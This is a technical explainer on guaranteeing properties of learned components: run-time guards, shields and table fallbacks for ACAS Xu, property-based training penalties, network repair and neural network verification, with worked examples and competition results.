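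In a *safety envelope*, a conventionally programmed component enforces the whole safety requirement by setting limits, and the learned component chooses freely within them. In a car, the programmed part could calculate the highest speed from which the car can stop before the nearest obstacle, while a network picks a comfortable speed below that. Engineers then don't have to trust the network, but they still have to trust the programmed part, the distance sensor, the figures for the brakes, and the wiring that prevents the network from bypassing the limit. The design works only if a stricter requirement that engineers can program, such as avoiding all obstacles, is good enough.

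An envelope can also act too late. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the guard checks the distance to a stationary obstacle twice a second and brakes if it is 40 metres or less. It may measure 41 metres and do nothing. Half a second later the obstacle is 31 metres away, and the car hits it at 9.5 m/s. The guard must therefore act at 50 metres, to allow for the 10 metres the car covers between checks. On a wet road that halves the braking force, it would have to act at 90 metres.

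A *gated classifier* applies the partial specification before the model sees the input. For pedestrians, a programmed rule could reject anything taller than 8 feet and accept any figure that meets a sufficient condition. Only the undecided cases go to the network, which developers can train on such cases alone. There is no delay, because the gate acts first on every input, but the network cannot correct the gate's mistakes. If someone is standing on a ladder and the sensor measures both as one object, the gate rejects a real person.

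In a *run-time check*, a monitor tests the model's answer against the specification after the model produces it. If the input violates the precondition, nobody should rely on the output. If the output violates the postcondition, the model has made an error. The monitor then switches the function off and puts the system into a safe state. People who rely on this check must trust the monitor and the specification, and the system must have a safe state available. A parked car has one, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway may not, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

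### Switching to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex* architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when necessary. Salay and Czarnecki adapt this design to classifiers. If a pedestrian detector has low confidence, the system falls back on a cautious rule that treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. That rule would be impractical for every object on the road, but it is acceptable for the doubtful ones. The confidence measure is the weak point, because the system does not switch to the rule when the detector is wrong but has high confidence.

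*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a guard for a Collins Aerospace system that steers an aircraft on the ground. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The guard checks the aircraft's position instead of the network's confidence. Separate monitors make their own estimates, and a conventional program orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt.

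The guard checks both where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked, so it can act while there is still room. Stopping unnecessarily on a runway is also undesirable, so the guard first slows the aircraft. This shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to recover.

To provoke failures, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. It did the same for a network trained on afternoon images and tested at noon. These demonstrations do not show how often the monitor would fail in regular use.

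A guard that shares the model's sensor will also share its errors, such as the broken distance sensor's false reading of 100 metres. Cofer's system therefore has three different ways of tracking the aircraft:

- The preferred monitor adds up velocity readings from satellite navigation.
- A conventional image-processing program detects the centreline. It takes over if satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate, and can correct the satellite estimate.
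- An inertial monitor adds up accelerations from the last good position, and is used only when the other two are unavailable.

Fog could stop both the network and the line detector from working, but not the other two monitors. The last monitor uses inertial estimates, which drift, so it is reliable only for a limited time. A separate statistical check of whether the camera image resembles the training data helps decide when the network can resume control.

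Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because the aircraft can stop and its position can be measured in other ways. But a monitor for a pedestrian detector would need an independent way to recognise pedestrians, which is the problem the network was built to solve.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

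In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may try dangerous ones. A *shield* checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. It uses a model of the system's physics to predict which states could follow. If a backup controller could keep the system safe starting from any of those states, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts instead. Provided the system starts in a state that the backup controller can handle, it will stay in states that the controller can handle.

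Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, gives the example of a robot that is p metres from a wall and can choose a new speed v once per control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds. A shield can prevent a collision by allowing only speeds with v × T ≤ p, since the robot then cannot reach the wall before its next decision, when it can choose to stop. At 2 metres, with T = 0.5, the shield may allow up to 4 m/s. But if a cycle takes 0.6 seconds, the robot would travel 2.4 metres at that speed, so it hits the wall. Errors in the assumed physics or the measured distance can break the promise too.

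Min and Azizan object that shields separate learning from enforcement. A shield's override is usually not a smooth function, so the model cannot be trained through it, and they argue that performance often suffers. Their projection avoids this problem but still depends on knowing the physics. In their obstacle test, the limits on steering commands came from a known model of the vehicle, so if that model were wrong, the limits would be wrong too.

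### Falling back to the original table

Unlike most learned components, the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has a complete specification. Engineers calculated the best advisory for each of a vast number of situations in advance and stored the results in five tables, one for each previous advisory. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), each table takes 944 MB, which is a problem for the small computers on drones. Nine networks totaling about 0.5 MB can replace each table.

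Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks gave the right advisory in 92% to 99% of situations that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that needed a turn, where accuracy matters most. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that the networks' errors affect the safety of the whole flight.

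Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keep the networks but add the parts of the table that they get wrong. Before the flight, the team:

1. divides the space of possible inputs into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values;
2. uses a verifier to try to prove, for each box, that the network can give only advisories that the table also gives there;
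3. stores the table entries for every box where the proof fails.

In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the program uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network. It therefore switches to the table before the network can issue a wrong advisory.

If a proof fails, the box goes to the table, which uses more memory but doesn't reduce safety. A verifier that fails to prove some boxes is therefore still useful, as long as it is sound. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, reports that with both aircraft at fixed speeds, verifiers proved between 84% and 94% of 304,000 boxes. With varying speeds, there were about 36.8 million boxes. The most successful method proved 93.4% of them in 29 days, leaving about 2.4 million for the table.

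In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built similar hybrids for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the errors, rather than proving anything about boxes. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points in the first system and 97.77% in the second. With the stored corrections, the hybrids match the tables at every grid point.

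That guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas the proofs for boxes also cover the space between them. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point. It is unclear whether the original design does the same, because Christensen and colleagues write that it interpolates between grid points, but Boniol and colleagues write that it uses the nearest one.

The memory saving is also smaller than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids, which take 4.8 and 223 MiB, with the full ACAS X, which takes at least 4 GiB. But the hybrids cover simplified systems with far fewer grid points, about 2.2 million and 36.5 million. A plain list storing each point's advisory in one byte would take only about 2 and 35 MiB, and would be exact without a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the larger hybrid to about 20 MiB,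 which would be smaller than the plain list.

Boniol and colleagues also do without networks. They convert each full ACAS Xu table into a *binary decision diagram*, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the grid position that merges branches leading to the same answers. The result gives exactly the same advisories as the table and takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB. On a desktop computer it took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks. It stores only the best advisory, so it cannot combine scores for several approaching aircraft. The hybrids of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation, because their networks learn only the best advisory.

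An exact copy of the table also copies its faults. When Boniol and colleagues checked ten published safety properties of ACAS Xu, four failed on at least one table. Earlier researchers had verified these properties only on some of the networks, so a property may be too strict for other situations, or the table may be wrong there. Matching the table doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't correct a wrong measurement of the other aircraft's position, and the system would then return the right advisory for a different encounter.

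## Training towards a property and repairing violations

When a property doesn't suit clipping, projection layers or a monotone design, a developer can train an ordinary network with a penalty for violations. This soft constraint discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so the developer still has to check the trained network and may have to repair it.

### Turning a formula into a penalty

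Networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. This method can't use a logical formula directly, because a formula is either true or false, with no degrees of error to reduce. A *differentiable logic* is a set of rules for translating a formula into a number that shrinks as the model comes closer to satisfying it.

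Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, proposed one of the first such logics for machine learning. Its main rules are short:

| Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | penalty of A × penalty of B |

The penalty is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the formula is true for the given input and weights. DL2 has no separate rule for "if A, then B". *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 rewrites this as "not A, or B".

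Property 1 therefore becomes "d is above 10, or v is at most 5", with the penalty

max(10 − d, 0) × max(v − 5, 0)

The speed network with the spike permits 8 m/s at 7 metres. The distance is 3 short of the 10 in "above 10" and the speed is 3 over the 5 in "at most 5", so the DL2 penalty is 3 × 3 = 9. At exactly 10 metres, the first factor would be zero even though "above 10" is false, so DL2 adds a small constant to it.

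The same 8 m/s at 9.9 metres would get a penalty of only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, though it is no safer. DL2 can avoid this by taking simple conditions on the input out of the formula. The program is then limited to distances up to ten metres, and the penalty is max(v − 5, 0), which is 3 in both cases.

Suppose the height h of the spike is the only number that training can change. The speed at 7 metres is 5 + h, so the penalty there is h. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent lowers h from 3 to 2.5, then to 2, and removes the spike after six steps. In a real network, the program adds the penalty to the ordinary error, and the developer chooses how much weight it gets.

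### Zero penalty at the training points

The spike disappears only if training includes a distance between 6 and 8 metres. At the four training distances (2, 5, 10 and 100 metres), the network with the spike permits the same speeds as the original, so the penalty is zero and training leaves the network unchanged.

More training points help only if something limits the output between them. Suppose the points are 0.1 metres apart, the speed is at most 5 m/s at each, and it changes by at most 3 m/s per metre. Every position between them is within 0.05 metres of a point, so the speed never exceeds 5 + 3 × 0.05 = 5.15 m/s. Without a limit on the slope, a spike in speed could fit between two points, however close they are. With many inputs, a grid this fine would also need far too many points.

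Fischer and colleagues therefore search for violations during training. Starting from each training example, the program moves the input step by step towards violating the property, here by pushing v above 5, and then trains on the input it reaches. This search can also fail. If it starts at 2 metres, it reaches 5 metres and stops, because the output is flat from there to 6 metres. If it starts at 10 metres, it does not move.

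On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, DL2 training raised the share of test images that met a robustness property from 0% to 99.95%, with no loss of accuracy. On pictures of clothing, it raised the share that met a limit on the rate of change from 0% to 98.64%, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 81.1%. Training with such properties took about ten times as long per pass through the data. These shares count images for which a search found no violation, which does not prove that none exists.

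Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, measured how large the difference can be. They trained classifiers on pictures of clothing and footwear. The property required the correct label to score at least as high as every label from the other group, even after small changes to the pixels. They then searched for violations and ran a verifier for up to 30 seconds per image. STL is an earlier logic adapted from one for signals over time, and QLL is their own quantitative linear logic.

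| Penalty | Accuracy | Search found no violation | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |

With the DL2 networks, the search found a nearby violation for 0.2% of the images, while the verifier found one for about 32%. These figures are averages over five training runs, and the proved share for QLL varied widely between runs. The paper's introduction gives 97.4% for QLL on the same property.

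QLL differs from DL2 in two ways. Its penalty for "v is at most 5" is simply v − 5, which becomes negative when the property holds. The slope therefore never disappears, and training can continue to build up a safety margin. For "A and B", QLL uses a smooth version of the maximum. If the two penalties are 3 and 1, one setting gives

log(e³ + e¹) = 3.13

Training then gives 88% of the weight to the larger violation and 12% to the smaller one. The ordinary maximum would ignore the smaller one, and DL2's sum would weight both equally. However, smoothing can hide a violation of "A or B". At the same setting, two requirements each violated by 0.3 get a combined penalty of −0.39, as if one of them held.

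The comparison may also be unfair to DL2, because Flinkow and colleagues search for inputs that increase the penalty, and DL2's penalty is flat wherever the property holds. The original DL2 search instead reduces the penalty for the opposite property, and that penalty has a slope there.

QLL did not solve every task. In one, a network had to read the visible faces of a die without ever reporting two opposite faces. This property was proved in 14.7% of cases with QLL, 3.2% with DL2 and 6.2% with no penalty. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) says it is still unclear which logic is best for training. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the penalty and the formula given to the verifier sometimes express different properties, and recommend generating both from a single specification.

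### Training on whole regions

A penalty can also cover every input in a region. The training program calculates an upper limit on the output over the region and penalises the amount by which this limit breaks the property. If the penalty reaches zero, the calculation proves that the property holds for every input in the region.

The simplest way to get such a limit is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. The table shows interval arithmetic applied to the original speed network, which satisfies Property 1. The third ReLU is zero throughout.

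| Distances (m) | ReLU(d) | ReLU(d − 5) | Upper limit on v (m/s) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 to 7.5 | 5 to 7.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 to 10 | 7.5 to 10 | 2.5 to 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The limit of 10 m/s comes from combining the highest value of the first ReLU with the lowest value of the second, which never occur together because both depend on the same distance. Splitting a region tightens the limit. But beyond five metres, each halving only halves the penalty, which never reaches zero because the true output is exactly the 5 m/s that Property 1 allows. If Property 1 allowed 5.1 m/s, pieces 0.1 metres wide would be enough. A more precise method that tracks the relation between the two ReLUs would calculate d − (d − 5) = 5 and prove the property immediately.

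Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, combine training with splitting, using one of these more precise methods. Their program repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the output limits for each region and the resulting penalties.
2. Stop if all penalties are zero and the network is accurate enough.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the penalties and the ordinary error together.
4. Split the regions with the largest penalties.

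They tried this on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, of which 36 violated at least one of their safety properties. All 45 satisfied their properties after training. The retrained versions of the 36 faulty networks agreed with the originals on 96.1% of test inputs on average. The nine that were already safe also changed, agreeing with their originals on 96.3%. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports a larger loss, of nearly 6 percentage points.

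The penalty did not reach zero on a second task, predicting whether two vehicles would collide. Training stalled with 481 of 500 local properties proved, compared with 328 for an earlier network, and accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%. Nothing guarantees that the penalty will reach zero. The limits may be too loose, the network may be too small, or gradient descent may settle on weights that no small change can improve. The properties may also contradict each other or the training data.

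### From counterexamples to constraints

Adding a verifier's counterexamples to the training data may not repair a network. Lin and colleagues tried this on eight ACAS Xu networks for 20 passes through the data. Most of the networks still violated their properties, and some became much less accurate. Correcting the output at one input can leave a violation right next to it or create one elsewhere.

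In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) turn each counterexample into a constraint that all later versions of the model must satisfy. Their model is a list of if-then rules instead of a neural network. Each rule has a value, and the model raises an alarm if the values of all the rules that apply add up to 0 or more.

Their example is a detector for *cryptojacking*, in which a website secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The detector looks at two features. One is whether the site uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and the other is how many background tasks, called web workers, it runs. The property is that more web workers never lower the score. The algorithm has two parts, a *booster* that improves accuracy and a *fixer* that removes violations:

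1. **Boost.** The booster adds a small decision tree to the model, written as rules.
2. **Verify.** A verifier searches all possible inputs for a violation. In the example, it finds two sites that both use WebAssembly. The one with one web worker scores higher than the one with three.
3. **Write a constraint.** The first site's score is the rule value R₁ and the second site's is R₂, so the constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂.
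4. **Check the constraints.** If the constraints collected so far contradict each other, the algorithm reports failure.
5. **Retrain.** The fixer trains for one pass through the data and moves the rule values to the nearest ones that obey every constraint. If training suggested R₁ = 0.8 and R₂ = 0.3, both would become 0.55.
6. **Repeat.** The fixer returns to step 2 until the verifier finds no violation. The booster then adds the next tree.

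A constraint on rule values applies to every pair of sites that triggers the same rules as the pair that led to it, so one counterexample can remove a whole group of violations. The constraints also accumulate, so a later repair cannot undo an earlier one.

The algorithm always stops, but it may fail. The constraints for the paper's five properties can never contradict each other, because setting every rule value to 0 satisfies them all. However, doing so makes the model useless.

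The properties concern detectors that attackers try to evade. A *low-cost* feature is one an attacker can change with almost no effort or money, such as the number of tweets an account posts. In the table, x and x′ are any two inputs, F is the score, and the settings are for a detector of Twitter spam accounts.

| Property | Requirement | Setting for Twitter spam |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one chosen feature rises and the rest stay fixed, F never falls (or never rises) | Following more accounts never lowers F, and having more followers never raises it |
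| Stability | If x and x′ differ in one chosen feature, their scores differ by at most c | c = 8 for each low-cost feature |
| High confidence | If the model is at least δ sure that x is malicious, changing low-cost features cannot remove the alarm | δ = 98%, for a change to any one such feature |
| Redundancy | To remove such an alarm, an attacker must change low-cost features in every one of M groups | M = 2, for any two of four groups |
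| Small neighbourhood | If no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, F changes by at most c × ε | ε = 0.1 and c = 50, so at most 5 |

The team based some of these requirements on market prices. In 6,125 forum posts offering Twitter accounts for sale, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. The detector may treat a short name as evidence of an honest account because an attacker has to pay more for one.

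Some settings give only weak guarantees. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a score of 4 means 98% confidence that an account is spam, and a score of −4 means 2%. A stability limit of 8 therefore allows an attacker to lower the confidence from 98% to 2% by editing a single feature, which the high-confidence property rules out.

The baseline for the Twitter test was an ordinary ensemble of trees that satisfied none of the properties. It detected 87.0% of the spam accounts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the legitimate ones. The model with all five properties detected 81.6% and wrongly flagged 2.4%. It therefore missed 184 of every 1,000 spam accounts, compared with 130 for the baseline, an increase of about 40%.

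Chen and colleagues also trained a network with DL2 penalties for the same five properties. A search found violations of four and left the fifth undecided.

The guarantee made training much slower. The median training time for the Twitter account models was 29 hours, compared with a minute for ordinary trees. On the largest data set, with 422,672 web links, it was three days, and the team reports no model for that data set that combines all the properties. Like the projection layers, the method also requires the allowed outputs to form a convex set.

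### Repairing a trained network

Retraining an existing network could change its behaviour everywhere and invalidate earlier test results, which may have taken months to collect. *Repair* changes a small part of the network instead. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines repair as finding a network that satisfies the property and differs from the original in at most k parameters.

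A change to few parameters can still be a large change in behaviour. The spike in the speed network comes from the term

3 ReLU(d − 6) − 6 ReLU(d − 7) + 3 ReLU(d − 8)

Replacing the first 3 with 0 satisfies Property 1 and changes only one weight. But nothing then cancels the other two parts of the term, so the permitted speed at 100 metres falls from 23 to −259 m/s.

A better repair also keeps specified outputs unchanged. The output is a weighted sum of the ReLUs, so a requirement at a given distance is a linear equation or inequality in the last-layer weights. Suppose a solver may change the three weights above but must keep the outputs at 10 and 100 metres. These two equations require the weights to be h, −2h and h, where h is the height of the spike. Property 1 at 7 metres requires 5 + h ≤ 5. The solution closest to the old value, h = 3, is h = 0, which restores the original network exactly.

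*NNrepair*, which Gopinath and colleagues describe as one use of their mined rules, works similarly. It changes either the last layer or an intermediate one and passes the constraints to a standard solver. When the constraints concern single inputs, the repair is guaranteed only for those inputs. Other methods cover whole regions, but *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) notes that provable repair has been limited to piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks, and to properties stated directly about the output. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* adds that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding can break a property that held for the continuous weights, so the rounded network has to be verified.

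Some repairs come with no proof. *DeepProv* (2025), for example, adjusts individual neurons to make image classifiers resist attacks. Accuracy under attack rose by about 55% on average, often with a negligible effect on accuracy for ordinary images. The repairs worked best against the attack they targeted and only partly against others.

For a controller that acts repeatedly, the faulty decision may come well before the accident. In the earlier example, a car at 20 m/s needed 40 metres to stop. At 31 metres every available action leads to a collision, so a repair must change what the controller does farther away. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate this for controllers that divide all possible situations into boxes and choose one action for each:

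1. Calculate every state that the system could reach, one control step at a time.
2. When some state leads to danger, look for another action that avoids it.
3. If no action does, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
4. Combine the required changes, making sure that no box needs two different actions.
5. Recalculate from the first step that the changes affect.

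The repair changes the controller's action only in the boxes it targets. The procedure always stops, though sometimes without an answer. Any controller it certifies is safe for the stated number of steps, provided the model of the system's physics is right. Kresse and colleagues used it to repair controllers for three simulated tasks, including cruise control and docking. They point out that repairing a network by training it further is not guaranteed to finish.

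### Choosing between the methods

Chen and colleagues' Twitter results allow a direct comparison for one property, monotonicity:

| Method | Spam found | False alarms | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | 87.0% | 2.3% | No |
| Trees with built-in monotonicity | 86.7% | 2.7% | Yes |
| Network with non-negative weights | 78.3% | 2.5% | Yes |
| Network trained with a DL2 penalty | 83.2% | 2.6% | No |
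| Rules trained on counterexamples | 83.2% | 3.2% | Yes |

The monotone trees did better than the counterexample method and needed no search for violations. A hard constraint is therefore the first thing to try when there is a good design with the property built in. A poor design can do worse than the alternatives, as the non-negative network did here.

A penalty is the better choice for a property that is only usually true, such as Property 2 with the broken distance sensor, because the model can still violate the property where the data strongly contradict it. The penalty can improve the model, but it does not guarantee that the property holds.

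Training with a penalty and verifying afterwards suits properties that must hold but that no known network design guarantees. Region-based penalties are the better option when the network is small enough, because they push the weights towards values for which a verifier can prove the property. The team should decide in advance what to do if the proof fails, for example by sending inputs from the unproved regions to a guard.

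These methods can also be combined. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) restricts the weights of a robot's controller to guarantee that the robot avoids danger, but relies on training and a later check to get it to the goal. If that check fails, the method retrains only the small networks responsible for the regions involved.

Repair makes the most sense when violations are few and confined to small regions, and when the existing network has test evidence worth keeping. After a repair, the team must verify every property again, including those that held before. For instance, lowering the spike to h = −1 would satisfy Property 1 but leave a dip at 7 metres that violates Property 2.

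## Checking a trained model against its properties

After training or repair, someone still has to check whether the network satisfies its properties. Testing may miss a violation. For example, tests at 6 and 8 metres would both miss the spike at 7. A verifier is a program that checks a whole range of inputs at once. It proves the property, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer when given enough time.

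### Proving Property 1 by hand

Most verifiers calculate limits on the model's output. One method is interval arithmetic, which region-based training also uses. For distances from 0 to 10 metres, it gives a permitted speed between −5 and 10 m/s. These limits are too loose to prove Property 1, and splitting the range at 5 metres proves it only for distances from 0 to 5 metres.

In the upper half, the first two ReLUs are both active, so keeping their formulas instead of only their ranges gives

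v = d − (d − 5) = 5.

This proves the upper half, which completes the proof of Property 1. The same calculation works for any ReLU network in a region where no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The network is linear there, so if the region is a box, the highest output is at one of its corners.

### Linear bounds and branching

A large network has too many ReLUs to split the region at every switch. *Linear bound propagation* instead encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

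αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier replaces each ReLU with one of these lines, working back through the layers until it has a linear expression in the inputs.

In the speed network, the second ReLU has a minus sign, so an upper limit on v requires the lower line:

v ≤ d − α(d − 5)

The limit is d when α = 0, which reaches 10, but it is exactly 5 when α = 1, which proves Property 1 from 0 to 10 metres without any split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the slopes of these limits to adjust α, much as training adjusts weights.

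Sometimes no choice of lines is tight enough, and the verifier has to split the region and bound each part separately. This method is called *branch and bound*. Suppose the task is to prove that the network with the spike never permits more than 8.5 m/s within ten metres. This is true because the spike peaks at 8 m/s.

1. **Bound.** From 0 to 10 metres, the tightest lines of this kind give an upper limit of 17.6 m/s, which is too high.
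2. **Branch.** The verifier splits the region at 7 metres, where one of the undecided ReLUs switches.
3. **Bound again.** From 0 to 7 metres, the new lines give v ≤ 5 + 3d/7, which is at most 8. From 7 to 10 metres, they give v ≤ 15 − d, which is also at most 8.
4. **Stop or continue.** Both limits are below 8.5, so the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier would split whichever parts it had not yet proved.

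Splitting cannot prove Property 1 for this network, because the network actually violates it by permitting 8 m/s at 7 metres. Many verifiers therefore search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof.

The competition shows how much branching adds. One entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds, but never branches. It solved 92 of the 186 problems about the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The three best tools, which do branch, solved all of them.

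### Why the worst case is exponential

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in every case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows how to turn a logic puzzle into a ReLU network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and m conditions, each satisfied when at least one of three given variable settings holds. The network has 4n + 2m + 1 neurons besides its inputs. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of conditions satisfied, and inputs in between never produce a higher output than the 0s and 1s they round to. The property "the output is at most m − 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

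The verification problem is co-NP-complete, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that can do that. A suitable counterexample makes it easy to confirm that a property is false, but a true property may have no short proof.

Real problems are often easier, because many ReLUs stay active or inactive throughout the region and need no split. How many do so depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs switch within the region but its outputs stay the same. On a set of 120 competition problems that included such networks, the two leading verifiers solved all of them, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 94.

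### Checking monotonicity

Property 2 compares two distances, so a verifier needs two copies of the speed network. One copy receives d and the other d′, with d ≤ d′, and the verifier looks for a case where v(d) > v(d′). *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that this problem is in the same complexity class as checking an output range, and that an existing range checker can solve it without modification. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already shown that checking monotonicity is hard in the worst case.

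Calculating separate limits for the two copies doesn't help here, because each copy's output lies between 0 and 5 within ten metres, which only shows that the difference is between −5 and 5. The verifier has to use the fact that the second input is larger. Let t = d′ − d. When the distance rises by t, each active ReLU rises by t and each inactive one stays at 0.

| Both distances lie between | Change in v |
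|---|---|
| 0 and 5 m | t |
| 5 and 10 m | t − t = 0 |
| 10 and 100 m | t − t + 0.2t = 0.2t |

No change is negative. If the two distances lie in different rows, we can compare their values of v through the values at the borders between those rows, as in v(3) ≤ v(5) ≤ v(10) ≤ v(40). This proves Property 2 for the whole domain.

Researchers are adapting branch and bound to such comparisons. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) does so for global robustness, which requires any two sufficiently close inputs to have similar outputs. Some comparisons need only one copy of the network. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes a check on a wildfire detector that should respond consistently as a target in the image becomes more intense. The team fixes one background and one target, then adds a layer in front of the network that scales the target's intensity. The resulting network's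 only input is the scaling factor, and an ordinary verifier can handle it. However, each check covers only one pair of background and target.

Another approach is to check that the slope is never negative. Polo-Molina and colleagues do this for networks with smooth activation functions, using an algorithm called LipVor. It first calculates a limit L on how fast the slope can change. If the slope at some point is a positive number s, it must stay positive within a distance of s/L. For example, a slope of 0.2 that changes by at most 0.05 per metre stays positive for 4 metres in each direction. The algorithm evaluates the slope at more points until these neighbourhoods cover the whole domain.

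LipVor cannot certify a flat stretch, such as the speed network's output between 5 and 10 metres, because a slope of 0 gives a neighbourhood of size 0. It also does not suit ReLU networks, because their slope jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. For those networks, Polo-Molina and colleagues point to an earlier method that takes a lot of computation because it solves an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for the ReLUs.

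### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The ACAS Xu networks were important to the development of modern verification tools. According to documentation from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, there are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network has about 13,000 parameters.

Reluplex, introduced in 2017, takes its name from "ReLU" and "simplex", the standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function, and then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when a ReLU needs repeated correction, which often avoids most of the splits.

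The developers wrote ten properties for the networks. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The developers later checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network. The competition still uses these 186 problems (4 × 45 + 6).

In 2026, the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186 problems, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. Some of this progress comes from faster hardware, and some from linear bounds and better branching.

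Some of the 47 violations may not be faults in the networks, because Boniol and colleagues found that some of the properties also fail on the original tables.

### Verifiers in 2026

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track, with 3,373 problems in total. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each incorrect answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. The table shows the top four tools.

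| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems solved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) had also ranked α,β-CROWN first in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write over two months. It came within 3% of the winner's score.

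The competition also introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, the file format in which users state properties for verifiers. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two copies of a network into a larger one to check monotonicity. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then cannot reuse results about one copy for the other, and that the file it checks is not the file that will run in the product.

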